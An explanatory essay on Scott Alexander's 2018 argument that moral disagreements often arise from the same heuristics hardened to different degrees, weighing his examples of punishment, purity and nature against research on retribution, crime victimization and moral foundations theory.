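# Scott Alexander on value differences as crystallized metaphysical heuristics

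## The dispute over value differences and Alexander's ladder

*Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* is an essay on moral disagreement that the American psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander published on Slate Star Codex on 24 July 2018. Alexander argues that people who appear to hold opposed values often start from the same heuristic, a rule of thumb or instinct that usually gives a good result without calculation, but then treat it differently. Some work out what the heuristic was for and drop it where it no longer serves that purpose, while others value it for its own sake. His examples include the wish to see criminals suffer, sexual purity, property rights and the love of wild places.

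The thesis also matters for attempts to extrapolate human values by working out what people would value if they knew more and had reflected further. If a value is a hardened rule of thumb, it isn't obvious whether people who learn the rule's purpose should give up the value.

In Slate Star Codex's *Classified Thread 2* (2017), Alexander described his blog as part of the rationalist community, a movement of "philosophy enthusiasts, transhumanists, effective altruists" and others that included a few hundred people in the San Francisco Bay Area. (Effective altruists look for the ways of giving and working that do the most good.) He considers himself a utilitarian. Consequentialism is the view that acts are right or wrong because of their results, and utilitarianism is the version that counts welfare. His own views are therefore on the calculating side of the contrast he draws.

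Alexander made the argument in three Slate Star Codex posts within one week of July 2018. *Fundamental Value Differences Are Not That Fundamental* appeared on 18 July, according to the mirror site Slate Star Codex Abridged (2018). *The Whole City Is Center* refers to "yesterday's post" in its opening line, so it followed a day later. The essay on crystallized heuristics appeared on 24 July. SSC Podcast (2018) released audio versions in the same order, the first two on 21 July and the third on 27 July. Alexander (2018) returned to moral disagreement on 25 September in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*.

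### Ozy's case and Alexander's reply

The dispute began with Ozy, who writes the blog Thing of Things. As Alexander reports Ozy's view, people may share values but disagree about facts, or they may disagree about the values themselves. Ozy was still answering Alexander on moral questions six years later, in *Weird Nerd Moralism* (2024).

Alexander uses foreign aid as an example. Suppose two people both want to help poor countries, but one thinks aid helps and the other thinks it props up corrupt governments. They are allies who can investigate the question together, and good enough evidence would end their disagreement. Now suppose one wants to help poor countries and the other thinks a country should look after only its own citizens. No evidence about the effects of aid will resolve this disagreement. Each considers the other a monster, though they may keep the peace for practical reasons.

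Ozy put American liberals and conservatives in this last position. In a passage that Alexander quotes in edited form, Ozy wrote that conservatives will sacrifice justice, equality and happiness to defer to unjust authority, help the undeserving rich and police other people's sex lives. Ozy saw some room for compromise, because open war would be unpleasant for everyone, but concluded that by Ozy's values "about half the country is evil", and that it made sense to shame the expression of conservative values and to indoctrinate conservatives' children.

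Ozy appealed to psychological evidence, most likely moral foundations theory. Scientific American's *A Different Look at the Political Divide on Morality* summarizes the theory as saying that liberals put more weight on fairness and avoiding harm, while conservatives put more on purity, respect for authority and loyalty. Alexander says he is arguing against this theory.

Alexander grants the distinction between facts and values, but he doubts that people have the kind of values that would divide them so cleanly. He suggests that rationalists are prone to assuming they do because rationalists like models in which an agent has a single fixed goal, such as an AI that makes paperclips. Such an agent lacks common ground with an agent built for something else, but humans rarely work this way.

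Isolationists say that sending money abroad is wrong in principle, and cosmopolitans say that foreigners count exactly as much as fellow citizens, but hardly anyone follows either principle consistently. Alexander had never heard a cosmopolitan seriously propose moving most of the budget of Medicaid, the American health programme for the poor, to clinics in Africa, where a dollar goes much further. Nor had he heard anyone complain when the United States sent help to Japan after the Fukushima tsunami, and he knew of nativists who had given money to foreign disaster victims. He pictures a bell curve, with a few people at one end who oppose any spending abroad that doesn't directly help citizens at home, a few at the other who would send the Medicaid budget abroad, and most people in the middle, who want roughly the present level of aid. If any difference in values made someone an enemy, everyone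 on this continuous curve would have to treat almost everyone else as one.

On this account, principles come afterwards. Alexander imagines two people who behave the same way but profess opposite principles. Both care more about their wives than about strangers, and both give a token amount to the poor in Africa. One treats the preference for his wife as noise and says we must help everyone equally, while the other treats the donation as noise and says we must care most for those closest to us.

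This is a good argument against reading people's values off their slogans, but a weaker one for thinking the differences are small. Two people can both break their principles now and then and still give very different weights to foreigners, and those weights determine how they vote on the aid budget. Alexander more or less accepts this, agreeing that a gradual difference in values is still a difference in values. A later reply, Mistakes Were Made's *Are There Even Any Value Differences At All?*, picks out "continuous" as the key word in his conclusion. That seems right, because he claims that the differences are mostly matters of degree, not that they vanish.

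His evidence on immigration has a similar gap. He wrote that half of the liberals who now found opposition to immigration incomprehensible had opposed it ten years earlier, and that the Republican party had been 50 percent friendlier to immigrants in 2002 than in 2010. He infers that people have instincts in both directions and express whichever is politically convenient. But the survey asked about immigrants' hard work and talents, which he concedes is a factual matter, though he expects that a question about rights would have drawn much the same answers. If it would not have, people may have changed their beliefs about immigrants without changing their values.

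Alexander does admit that some value differences are fundamental, and one example is a disagreement with a former girlfriend. Both were utilitarians and agreed, by his count, on 99% of political and social questions. But she took it as axiomatic that creating extra happy people is good or even obligatory, for example by raising a population from 10,000 to 100,000, and he found it equally axiomatic that it is not. One of his worries was the Repugnant Conclusion, the result that a vast population of lives barely worth living would be better than a small one of excellent lives. They debated the matter perhaps a dozen times. They came to understand each other a little better and to think the problem hard, but "didn't come an inch closer to agreement".

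Alexander says he would accept the loss of half of all species in exchange for something useful, as long as the losses were random snails and sponges that nobody cared about. This horrified other environmentalists, including some who agreed with him on every live political issue. Yet he was not sure that he had any fundamental difference with the hijackers of September 11, because a person with his own values who believed their religious and political claims might have done the same. His case against Ozy rests mostly on this comparison. Deep value differences exist, but people who joined together to defeat the other party's values would still have many such differences among themselves.

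### Laziness, punishment and the same strategy by two routes

The post of 19 July opens with disputes that may not be about values. Two invented characters, Sophisticus and Simplicio, argue about Simplicio's cousin Larry, who promises to run errands and then plays video games. Sophisticus doesn't believe in laziness, and says people like Larry have anxiety, a vitamin deficiency, or an undiagnosed illness. But he agrees that nobody should hire Larry to look after an old, sick dog. He also concedes that the family has tried the obvious remedies, and that medication raised Larry's success rate from nothing to about 20%. The two men make the same predictions and decisions, and Simplicio can't see what they still disagree about except the word "laziness".

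Disagreement about punishment is harder to explain away in this way. Some people say outright that they want criminals to suffer whether or not it deters crime, and even Simplicio concedes that their values differ from those of someone who cares only about deterrence. Both characters end up appealing to reflective equilibrium, the state a person reaches by adjusting principles and particular judgements until they fit together, but neither can show that everyone would reach the same one.

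The ladder develops from a remark by Simplicio. He says that perhaps one person in a thousand could give the consequentialist defence of criminal justice, and that chimpanzees also need to discourage cheats. The whole defence would not fit in a chimpanzee's brain, so evolution supplied an urge to punish. Someone who follows the urge and someone who calculates the consequences are therefore carrying out nearly the same strategy, and they differ only where the urge misfires.

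### The four levels

Five days later Alexander generalized this. Everyone has to decide what to eat, whom to trust and how to deal with people who break the rules, but almost nobody can calculate the answers, so people rely on heuristics. Evolution provides some of these as instincts, and children pick up others before they are old enough to think about what they are doing. Cultural evolution, the gradual selection of customs that work, creates still more, along with institutions that enforce them.

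In the simplest case, a heuristic shows up as a feeling of attraction or aversion. When the feeling is strong enough, people explain it by an invisible quality in the thing itself, saying that a food is healthy or that a man deserves to suffer. Alexander calls such a quality a reified essence ("to reify" is to treat an idea as a thing). Some people then go further and commit themselves to the essence even where the original purpose is absent. It is then an endorsed value, which works as a terminal value, something a person wants for its own sake. Alexander says a heuristic crystallizes when it hardens from a feeling into a believed essence or an endorsed value.

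The remaining level is the explicit model, a worked-out account of what the heuristic achieves. An informed person can use it to decide case by case instead of relying on the feeling. Alexander puts the model first in each of his lists, but it need not come first in time. Creatures were punishing one another long before anyone wrote down game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice.

Alexander calls the whole range the ladder, and he writes that value differences "are people who operate at different levels of the ladder". His diagram and his prose are hard to reconcile on which end is the top, as he partly admits in a caption, so it is safer to describe someone as nearer the explicit model or nearer the endorsed value.

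Punishment is the clearest case. At the level of the explicit model, a person looks for the penalties that best deter antisocial behaviour. The relevant theory includes the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating, though both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. It also includes tit-for-tat, the strategy of repaying each move in kind. Ordinary people feel anger when someone wrongs them. The essence that makes sense of this anger is justice, or moral desert, the idea that the world is out of balance until a crime is avenged. Alexander mentions the Erinyes, the Greek goddesses of vengeance, and the tradition running from ancient China to *Hamlet* in which a man who fails to avenge a serious wrong is a bad man. At the level of the endorsed value, wrongdoers must suffer even if their suffering prevents no future crime. Alexander observes that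 none of this follows from the game theory, but that it is a very good way of getting people to act in line with it.

An invented example, not Alexander's, shows where the two ends diverge. Suppose an offence gains the offender 100, which he keeps even if the police catch him, and he weighs gains against losses by their average. If the chance of capture is one in four, his average loss from a penalty *F* is *F*/4. The penalty deters him only if *F*/4 > 100, so it must be above 400. If the police improve and the chance rises to one in two, the penalty deters him when *F*/2 > 100, so anything above 200 is enough.

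The explicit modeller therefore halves the penalty. A believer in desert has no such reason to, because better police cameras don't change what the offender deserves. Before the police bought the cameras, both might have settled on a sentence just over 400 and never found out that they disagreed. The modeller can also be the harsher of the two. If the chance of capture fell to one in ten, deterrence would need a penalty above 1,000, and the believer in desert might well call that unjust.

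Alexander had touched on this point in the dialogue of 19 July. Simplicio says there that people who reason about punishment but forget to adjust for the chance of catching the criminal will punish by the wrong amount, while people who follow their evolved urges get it more or less right. That is plausible for the conditions in which the urge evolved, but it is harder to see how an urge suited to one rate of capture would adjust when the rate doubles.

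Alexander applies the same levels to sexual purity. The explicit model is an estimate of how likely a partner is to carry a sexually transmitted disease. The feeling is disgust at having sex with somebody who "sleeps around". The essence is purity, which virgins have and people with many partners lack. The endorsed value is that promiscuity is wrong even when disease can be effectively prevented. Someone who has had a hundred partners and never caught anything is considered impure, even though they are a safe partner. Alexander notes that modern people can identify such a person, which medieval people had no way to do.

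Alexander anticipates the objection that disease was too small a matter to produce such widespread rules, and replies that before antibiotics about 10% of city-dwellers had syphilis, with a mortality of up to 20%. These figures are evidence that the danger was serious, but not that it produced the rules. The first recorded European outbreak of syphilis dates from the 1490s, long after Europeans had codes of sexual purity, so other diseases would have to account for much of their origin. The codes also fell mainly on women, as he says himself, although men pass on infections too. A concern with paternity would explain this imbalance better. He allows for purposes other than disease prevention, and the ladder doesn't depend on this one, but someone who thinks purity was always about something else will not recognize the explicit model as a description of the rule's purpose.

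Three more of his examples need less comment.

| | Explicit model | Feeling | Reified essence | Endorsed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | Count calories and nutrients | Hunger and fullness | Some foods are inherently healthy | Eat only organic food, even with no measurable benefit |
| Property | Letting people keep what they produce encourages production | Anger when someone takes what is yours | Natural rights, from God or natural law | Nobody may take property, whatever the effect on production |
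| Nature | Plants mean a hospitable place with food; bare rock does not | Contentment among plants, gloom among concrete | "Nature" | Preserve nature whether or not humans benefit |

Food is the mildest of these examples. Most people could not say why spinach is healthy and potato chips are not. Treating health as something inside apples works well enough, but it fails when someone blends a thousand apples into an elixir to get extra health.

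### Between the ends

Few people are entirely at one end of the ladder. Alexander knows that he cannot catch HIV by touching infected blood on a chair, but he would still hesitate to touch it. He would rather admit that this is silly and keep hesitating than invent a false medical reason and mislead other people about the risk. His own aversion makes him more sympathetic to people who feel it far more strongly. People may also move along the ladder depending on their education, their experience and the subject.

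Observers can easily misjudge where somebody stands. Alexander writes that religious communities that prize purity understand the biology of infection as well as anyone. He suggests that they may value purity as a terminal good, may believe that the old rule still predicts risk better than a fresh calculation would or has since gained another use, or may just be following an instinct. Somebody who keeps the rule because they trust it as a predictor is much closer to the explicit model than their conduct suggests, and new evidence about risk could change their mind.

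All of this assumes that people on different rungs share the purpose at the explicit end. Fluffy Buffalo, a commenter on the essay, objected that they often do not, and suggested imagining a communist's or a devout Muslim's utopia working exactly as advertised and asking whether you would want to live there. If you would not, you disagree with the people who would about more than means. Another commenter replied that Alexander was speaking of most people in a society, and was only urging readers to expect fewer intractable differences than they do.

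This objection applies to one of Alexander's own two hard cases from 18 July but not the other. The quarrel over species fits the ladder well. He wants forests because people enjoy them, and he would trade away the snails, while his friends want nature preserved whether or not anybody benefits. The quarrel over extra happy people does not fit, because he and his former girlfriend were both utilitarians, neither was defending a rule of thumb against the other's calculation, and they shared no further purpose that would settle whether adding a happy person makes the world better.

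## What hardens a heuristic, and what the evidence shows

Alexander still has to explain why one person keeps a heuristic as a loose feeling while another hardens it into a value. He guesses that people may harden a heuristic because they have met the danger it guards against, because they lack the education or ability to replace it with a model, or because they care about the system it protects. In his main example, he also assumes that people want wrongdoers to suffer more than deterrence requires. Psychologists and criminologists have studied all of these questions, but seldom with anything like the ladder in mind, so their measurements often fall just short of testing his claims.

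### Desert and deterrence

Most punishment serves both vengeance and deterrence. A fine hurts the offender and also teaches him something, so a person's willingness to impose it doesn't reveal which effect they wanted. *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* separated the two motives by keeping some punishments secret, since someone who cares only about deterrence has no reason to punish in secret. In the experiment, one player could reduce another's payoff. In the open condition, the target received a written message telling him whether this had happened. In the hidden condition, he received no message and couldn't work it out from his final payoff, because the same total could arise in many ways. The punishers had to pass a quiz on the difference between the conditions.

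*The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children* applied the same idea to children. Each child could spend coins to reduce the payoff of another player, the distributor. On average, the children spent 4.55 coins in a control condition and 5.10 when the punishment was hidden. They spent 6.18 when it was private and could teach the distributor a lesson, and 6.38 when it was public and could also deter others. These differences put spending on retribution at about half a coin and the extra spending on prevention at 1.1 to 1.3 coins.

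These results are in slight tension with Alexander's claim that children can't understand game theory and mostly run on instinct and taboo, because the children in this experiment punished more when punishment could do some good. The results don't refute him, since an instinct may be sensitive to whether the offender finds out. But they suggest that the early urge to punish is less purely retributive than the idea of desert that people later build on it.

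Adults judging legal cases look much more retributive. In *The outrage heuristic*, Sunstein (2024) reviews a decade of research he did with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and others. They found that people judge how outrageous an act was and punish in proportion. When participants rated personal injury cases on short numerical scales, their outrage closely predicted how severely they wanted to punish.

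Two of the experiments bear directly on deterrence. In one, participants read about wrongdoing that might call for punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation to punish the wrongdoer. Different participants read the same case with different probabilities that the wrongdoer would be caught. The probability did not affect the awards, although deterrence depends on it. In the other, participants judged officials who adjusted penalties to the odds of detection. Strong majorities rejected both lowering a penalty because detection was likely and raising one because detection was unlikely.

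Simplicio trusted evolved urges to get the penalty roughly right, but ordinary people in these experiments did not adjust it for the chance of capture, even when told the probability.

It is less clear how far along the ladder this puts them. People may ignore the odds of detection only because they have never thought about why the odds would matter, and Sunstein notes that people do care about deterrence. The participants' rejection of the officials' policy is better evidence of an endorsed value, because they saw the adjustment and turned it down. But some may have objected to giving two people different penalties for the same act, which is a commitment to equal treatment rather than to suffering.

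### Exposure to crime

Alexander's great-grandmother was usually kind and forgiving, but she became more vengeful after someone close to her was murdered. He found he could partly reproduce the change in himself by vividly imagining terrible crimes against people close to him. In the Slate Star Codex essay, he connects this with the saying that "a conservative is a liberal who has been mugged". He also mentions research linking lower rates of infectious disease to more tolerant and individualist societies, though a correlation between societies can't show how exposure affects an individual.

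Criminologists have tested the saying about muggings many times and found little support for it. Unnever, Cullen and Fisher (2007), in *A Liberal is Someone Who Has Not Been Mugged*, controlled for other influences on public opinion and found no discernible link between being a crime victim and holding conservative views. Nor were victims more likely to support the death penalty or harsher courts. King and Maruna (2009), in *Is a Conservative Just a Liberal Who Has Been Mugged?*, surveyed 940 people in the south of England and also found that victimization had no effect on punitive attitudes. Those attitudes were associated with anxiety about the national economy and distrust of fellow citizens. Van Kesteren (2009), in *Public Attitudes and Sentencing Policies Across the World*, used crime surveys from more than 30 countries and found that recent victims were no more in favor of imprisonment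 than other people.

Kleck and Jackson (2017), in *Does crime cause punitiveness?*, came closer to the great-grandmother's situation because they included crimes against people the respondent knew. In American national survey data, neither these crimes nor the respondent's own victimization was associated with more support for the death penalty or for longer sentences. But few people in a general survey will have lost somebody to murder, so the result can't rule out that a loss like hers makes people more punitive.

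Fear of crime might affect punitive attitudes more than being a victim does. Costelloe, Chiricos and Gertz (2009), in *Punitive Attitudes Toward Criminals*, interviewed 2,250 randomly selected Florida residents and found that fear and concern about crime strongly predicted punitive attitudes, while experience as a victim did not. Kleck and Jackson found no such effect of fear. The findings may conflict partly because surveys that ask about "fear" can measure different things. Armborst (2017), in *How fear of crime affects punitive attitudes*, analysed a representative survey of 1,272 people in Germany and found that different emotional and cognitive responses to crime had distinct effects on punitive attitudes.

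If fear does matter, it fits Alexander's experiment on himself better than it fits the saying, since he was imagining the crimes. In that case, local television news might harden people as much as a robbery does. Kleck and Jackson found that people who watched more of it were more punitive, although people who already favour harsh sentences may also be drawn to crime reports.

The claim is that being a victim changes people, but a survey taken once can only compare victims with other people. Suppose that people who live in city centres are more lenient than average and also more likely to be robbed. Robbery could then make every victim harsher and still leave victims no harsher than everybody else. Researchers can adjust for where people live, but not for differences they haven't measured. Studies that interview the same people repeatedly test the claim better, and they give Alexander more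 support.

Visconti (2019), in *Policy Preferences after Crime Victimization*, used such data from Brazil and surveys from 18 Latin American countries. He found that crime victims became more likely to support "iron-fist" measures, including state repression, and valued democracy less.

An Italian study, *Criminal victimisation fosters conservatism among people living in areas with high unemployment*, followed about 450 people through four surveys between October 2002 and January 2007. The researchers placed each person's preferred party on a left-right scale and found no overall shift after a crime. However, victims in counties with high unemployment moved towards more conservative parties, while those in counties with low unemployment did not move significantly. The researchers also expected a larger shift where crime was common, but did not find one. Only 11% of the participants, about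 50 people, had been victims, so the difference between counties rests on very few cases. Voting intention is also a poor measure of vengefulness, because people choose parties for many reasons.

The Brazilian result is the best evidence for exposure, but it is hard to place on the ladder. A victim may support an iron fist because criminals deserve it, or because crime now seems more common and milder methods seem to have failed. A victim with the second reason has only updated an estimate in an explicit model. Alexander expects both changes to happen together, because he thinks the experiences that make people feel drawn to justice also make them overestimate the benefits of deterrence. That is plausible, but it means that a rise in support for harsh policies isn't enough to show that anyone's heuristic has hardened. An experiment with hidden punishment, run on the same people before and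 after a crime, would come much closer to showing this.

### Education and ability

Alexander thinks less educated or less able people probably rely more on instinct and taboo, while more able people are better at using explicit models, or at least expect to be. He points to widely replicated findings that people with higher IQs and more education tend to be less socially conservative. He also notes that more able people do better on the Cognitive Reflection Test, which measures whether people stop to work a problem out or give the first answer that comes to mind.

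The correlation with social conservatism supports Alexander only if social conservatism measures how hardened a person's heuristics are. He says it is probably a stand-in for that, and gives sexual purity as an example. But his list of endorsed values also includes preserving nature for its own sake and insisting on organic food, which people don't usually associate with a lack of education. A researcher who asked about preserving nature instead of sexual purity might well find that educated people had the more hardened heuristics.

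Evidence on whether views about punishment differ by education is mixed. Sunstein and his collaborators asked thousands of people to rate personal injury cases, then sorted them into imaginary juries, some made up only of well-educated people and others only of less educated people. These juries agreed about which acts were outrageous and how severely to punish them. But Van Kesteren found that education was an important independent predictor of how punitive a person was.

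Neither result settles the matter, because a person's preferred sentence doesn't reveal how they arrived at it. Somebody can favour long sentences because they have read that prison works. Two juries can also agree when one decides by calculation and the other out of anger, as Alexander would predict for everyday cases. A direct test would repeat the detection experiment and compare people by education. If he is right, the educated participants should be the ones who adjust the award.

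### Authority and the systems people care about

Alexander's last explanation is that people harden the rules that protect a system they want to succeed. It is partly a reply to moral foundations theory. *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) reported four studies that supported the theory's contrast between liberals and conservatives.

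Alexander doubts that liberals lack respect for authority. When a vice-president of the NAACP, the American civil rights organization, asks an employee for a report by next week, the employee will probably write it, partly for fear of being fired, but also because the organization would fail if it couldn't get reports written. Union members will probably strike when their leader tells them to, even if they don't feel like it, because they have no power unless they act together.

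Alexander cites experiments by Frimer and colleagues, who found that people asked to imagine an authority think of a police officer or a military commander, figures whom conservatives respect more than liberals do. When the researchers instead described an environmental organization coordinating its activists, liberals were much more likely to say people should respect its leaders.

Alexander is less impressed by a later study that used similar substitutions. In that study, liberals agreed that a dead hero is better than a live coward when the statement was about preventing global warming. He suspects they would agree with anything that sounded friendly to the environment. He calls all this research questionable and preliminary, and proposes better pairs of questions. He would ask whether it is dangerous to show too much mercy to people who commit crimes, then ask the same about gun violence.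 He would also ask whether Barack Obama's opponents should have treated him with respect as president, then ask the same about Donald Trump. A third pair compares obeying a chief executive with obeying a union leader. He guesses conservatives would still turn out slightly more hardened, but that the two sides would be closer than people think.

Even good answers to these questions would not show that a heuristic has hardened. Liberals who want environmental activists to follow their leaders apply the rule selectively, but they may do so for the explicit reason that disorganized campaigns fail. To test for hardening, a researcher would have to ask whether activists should obey an order that everyone knows will do the cause no good.

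Blumenau and Lauderdale (2023), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, tested the broader claim that the two sides have different moral intuitions. They thought earlier surveys had asked about principles that were too abstract. A question about disrespect for authority may make one person think of a child being rude to a parent and another of a soldier refusing an order. So they used 74 short descriptions of particular wrongs, each violating one of the theory's five foundations, such as care or authority. Their 1,598 British and 2,375 American respondents saw these in pairs and chose the worse of the two or said they were about the same. One pair, for example, described a man who lies about how many days he has taken off work and a man who leaves his dog out in the rain as a punishment.

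The statistical model gives every wrong a severity score. In its simplest form, which ignores ties, it is

log(odds that people call A worse than B) = *s*<sub>A</sub> − *s*<sub>B</sub>

where *s* is the score. A difference of 1 therefore means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Blumenau and Lauderdale estimated separate scores for people on the left and on the right and then measured how closely the two sets agreed, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no relation. In another experiment, 2,321 Americans compared the abstract statements from the standard moral foundations questionnaire in the same way.

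| Groups compared | Particular wrongs | Abstract principles |
|---|---|---|
| British left and right | 0.94 | not tested |
| American liberals and conservatives | 0.91 | 0.35 |
| Strongly liberal and strongly conservative Americans | 0.82 | 0.05 |

People with different levels of schooling also ranked the particular wrongs very similarly but agreed less about the abstract principles.

This strongly supports Alexander's argument of 18 July that people with opposite principles may share most of their instincts. It is weaker evidence about the disputes that made Ozy want to shame conservatives, because the descriptions deliberately left out overtly political content. They also ranged from minor to serious wrongs, so people could disagree about many close cases and still produce similar rankings overall. And a ranking doesn't show how much anyone would give up to prevent the wrongs at the top.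 Small differences remained, and for care, authority and loyalty the most committed liberals and conservatives differed in the direction that moral foundations theory predicts.

### Why the disagreements last

If the instincts are this similar, the quarrels should be easier to settle than they are. Alexander explains this partly through his own reluctance to touch HIV-infected blood. If he had to either eat the blood or invent a plausible reason why the experts were wrong, he would invent the reason. He thinks people with strong feelings about sex or crime often do the same, and that when many people share a feeling, whole communities will look for justifications, build a philosophy around it and praise one another for believing it.

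Experiments on juries show that discussion can quickly strengthen the feelings a group starts with. Sunstein and his collaborators asked about 3,000 people to decide privately how severely to punish a defendant, on a scale from zero to eight, and then to agree on a verdict in groups of six. When the typical member wanted a severe punishment, the group chose an even more severe one. In a case about a man who nearly drowned because of a badly built yacht, the median award rose from $450,000 before discussion to $1 million afterward. Groups whose members initially favoured leniency became more lenient. These shifts occurred even though the members were strangers with no shared philosophy to defend.

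Alexander also thinks each side misjudges the other's position. Someone who believes in purity may think that a person who ignores it supports impurity, when that person is not using the idea at all. More often, he says, both sides understand practical arguments reasonably well, but each believes that only the other has abandoned reason. Libertarians say they want general prosperity and accuse communists of worshipping Equality regardless of the consequences. Communists say they want a flourishing society and accuse libertarians of upholding property rights no matter how much suffering results. Nativists and cosmopolitans accuse each other in the same way.

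These accusations last because they are partly true. Any large political alliance includes both people who want a practical result and people who value the essence that stands for it. Some supporters of tough sentences want less crime, and others want criminals to suffer. Some of their opponents doubt that stealing a CD-ROM deserves ten years in prison, and others think prison is torture and wrong no matter how much crime it deters. Each side can point to its own practical members and argue against the other's least practical ones.

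The reply by Mistakes Were Made explains the same stubbornness without relying on differences in values. Its main example is two polls of Republicans taken before President Trump attacked Iran. In one, only 23% favoured an attack. In the other, only 27% opposed it, but that question was conditional on a fact, which the reply takes to be that Iran was trying to build a nuclear weapon. On this reading, Republicans mostly agreed about what to do if Iran was trying to build one, but were unsure whether it was. The two figures exaggerate the contrast, because one counts supporters, the other counts opponents, and neither includes undecided people. Still, the wording seems to have mattered a great deal.

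A nativist who supports disaster relief may likewise hold a list of conditions that most people would accept. Aid is good if it reaches the victims, if the money has no better use at home, and if sending it doesn't destroy trust in the government. People check their list once against their general picture of the world, adopt a position, and then avoid checking again, because changing that picture is tiring and they may lose friends over it. Mistakes Were Made concedes that a settled preference for not checking begins to look like a value, which brings the reply close to Alexander's account. The remaining difference is that, on the factual view, someone who did check would change their position, while someone with an endorsed value would keep it.

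Some recent psychology research supports the factual view. According to PsyPost's *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, liberals and conservatives agree that marginalized groups and the environment are the most vulnerable to harm, but liberals see a much larger gap in vulnerability between them and everyone else. Conservatives rate the powerful and the divine as easier to harm than liberals do. Evidence could help to answer how easily a group comes to harm, but not whether anyone can harm the divine. The belief that the divine can be harmed looks more like one of Alexander's reified essences than a mistake about the facts.

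Punishment is the hardest case for the factual view. Participants in the damages experiment knew the chance of detection and had no political allies who would object to their using it, but it did not change how much they thought the wrongdoer should pay.

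## Whether a value's origin discredits it

Alexander thinks it is partly right to call those participants confused, along with anyone who still cares about purity or desert after learning what the ideas were for. On this view, explicit modellers have understood morality and everybody else is too stubborn or too slow to catch up. In the Slate Star Codex essay, however, he plays devil's advocate against it, arguing that heuristics often work better than the models people would replace them with, and that the modellers' own values began as heuristics too.

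### What explicit models leave out

An old heuristic has at least proved compatible with survival, and nobody can guarantee that of a new theory. Alexander's main example is Soylent, a drink designed from a list of known nutrients to replace ordinary meals. He thinks its research is mostly sound but calls leaving out cholesterol a blunder, claiming that a diet without any is dangerous in the long run. This is wrong for nearly everyone. The liver and other tissues make all the cholesterol the body needs, and vegans eat practically none. His mistake tends to support his general point, since he relied on a plausible model of nutrition that omitted the body's own production of cholesterol.

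He also describes patients whose digestive systems were so damaged that doctors had to feed them through a vein. In his account, they tended to develop an odd form of diabetes and die, until doctors discovered that the fluid lacked chromium. The medical evidence is weaker than this suggests. Doctors reported a handful of such cases, in which symptoms improved with chromium, and nutrition scientists still dispute whether people need it. Selenium is a better example, because some patients died of heart disease after long periods on fluids without it.

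Alexander sees the same danger in whole societies. He cites James Scott's book *Seeing Like a State*, a critique of "high modernism", in which central planners trust their own models and override custom. He imagines an extreme case in which planners can't say exactly why families should exist, so they hand every child to a Department of Child-Rearing. The planners' failure to explain families is poor evidence that families do nothing useful.

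A custom's long survival is a good reason for caution about discarding it, but survival is a low standard. A custom can keep a community going while treating some of its members badly, as codes of sexual purity often treated women. A long record also counts for less once conditions change. Purity rules lasted through centuries without antibiotics, so their survival is little evidence of how useful they are now.

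Simplicio makes a similar case for the urge to punish in the earlier Slate Star Codex dialogue. He imagines that he has beaten his wife and then takes a magic vow that prevents him from ever assaulting anyone again. He asks whether he can skip prison, since there is no longer any point in discouraging him. Sophisticus says no, because the punishment would discourage other people and because a threat is credible only if the authorities will carry it out even when it is too late to prevent the crime. Simplicio thinks many people who tried to calculate would overlook the need for credible threats, while an angry person would punish him without having thought about it.

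Alexander compares the angry person to the world's best golfer. Someone who could use physics to predict a ball's path almost as well as the golfer does by instinct would hardly look down on the golfer for relying on instinct. But the urge to punish deserves less trust than the golfer's instinct, because a golfer sees where every ball lands and can correct the next stroke, while somebody who demands a long prison sentence seldom finds out whether it prevented anything.

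Sophisticus also answers that even if God handed people a stone tablet stating exactly how much punishment would discourage future crimes, some would add a little more just to make the criminal suffer. They don't care whether the heuristic is accurate. Alexander's first argument defends people who trust an old rule because it works, so a value that people endorse whether or not it works needs a different defence.

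### Yellowstone and retribution

Suppose that the love of nature did come from a heuristic for finding food and water. People can now order pizza to a concrete lot, so the heuristic is obsolete. Suppose also that replacing the national parks with concrete would be very profitable, even after counting their practical benefits, such as storing carbon and providing species that might yield new drugs. Many people would still want to keep the parks. Simplicio uses this to defend his belief that criminals should suffer in proportion to the harm they did, whether or not it deters anyone. His argument runs roughly as follows:

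1. The love of wild places is a misfiring of an obsolete heuristic for finding food.
2. The desire for retribution is a misfiring of an obsolete heuristic for keeping a community safe.
3. If an origin of this kind is enough to discredit one of these values, it is enough to discredit the other.
4. Sophisticus knows where his love of Yellowstone comes from, and doesn't think that this discredits it.
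5. He therefore can't reject retribution on the ground of its origin alone.

The conclusion follows, but it is modest, because retribution may be bad for some other reason. Sophisticus first argues that he is happier in nature, which is a good consequence whatever caused it. Simplicio replies that he takes joy in watching murderers get what they deserve. Sophisticus then objects that retribution aims directly at suffering, which conflicts with other values they share, and that his wish for people to be happy is much stronger than his wish for retribution.

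Simplicio welcomes this framing, because if retribution is a good that other goods outweigh, it is like any other value that conflicts with others. He adds that saving Yellowstone also makes people worse off, because paving it over would bring jobs, cheaper housing and cheaper goods. Sophisticus says that this harm is only incidental. Simplicio asks whether he is relying on the distinction between acts and omissions, or on the idea that a person's feelings determine whether an act is right. Simplicio says that both are useful heuristics, and that he is as entitled to crystallize his own as Sophisticus is to crystallize these.

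Sophisticus gives up too early here. If someone found a way to provide the jobs and houses without touching the park, a lover of Yellowstone would be delighted. But Simplicio would object to a prison that deterred crime perfectly well without causing its inmates distress, because he wants the distress. Preserving wilderness conflicts with welfare only when land is scarce, while retribution always requires making somebody worse off. This difference matters to anyone who cares about other people's welfare, including that of criminals, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a murderer's welfare no longer counts.

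In the earlier dialogue, Sophisticus tries judging values by the standards of the evolutionary process that produced them. He suggests that excessive punishment may be wrong by those standards, while love of one's children is right. Simplicio answers that people may love kittens only because the urge to love children misfires. By this test, Sophisticus would have to give up his love of kittens too, and he doesn't want to. He falls back on his own admittedly arbitrary way of balancing his values, which approves of natural beauty and rejects retribution.

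### Utilitarianism on the ladder

Alexander says that Simplicio is being nice by not asking why the two of them treat welfare as the standard for judging everything else. Though a utilitarian himself, Alexander gives an evolutionary explanation for this too, in the same form he used for purity and punishment. The explicit model is that helping others brings help in return and raises a person's status. The feeling is empathy, or horror at suffering. The reified essence is "utility", and the endorsed value is that maximizing utility is the highest good.

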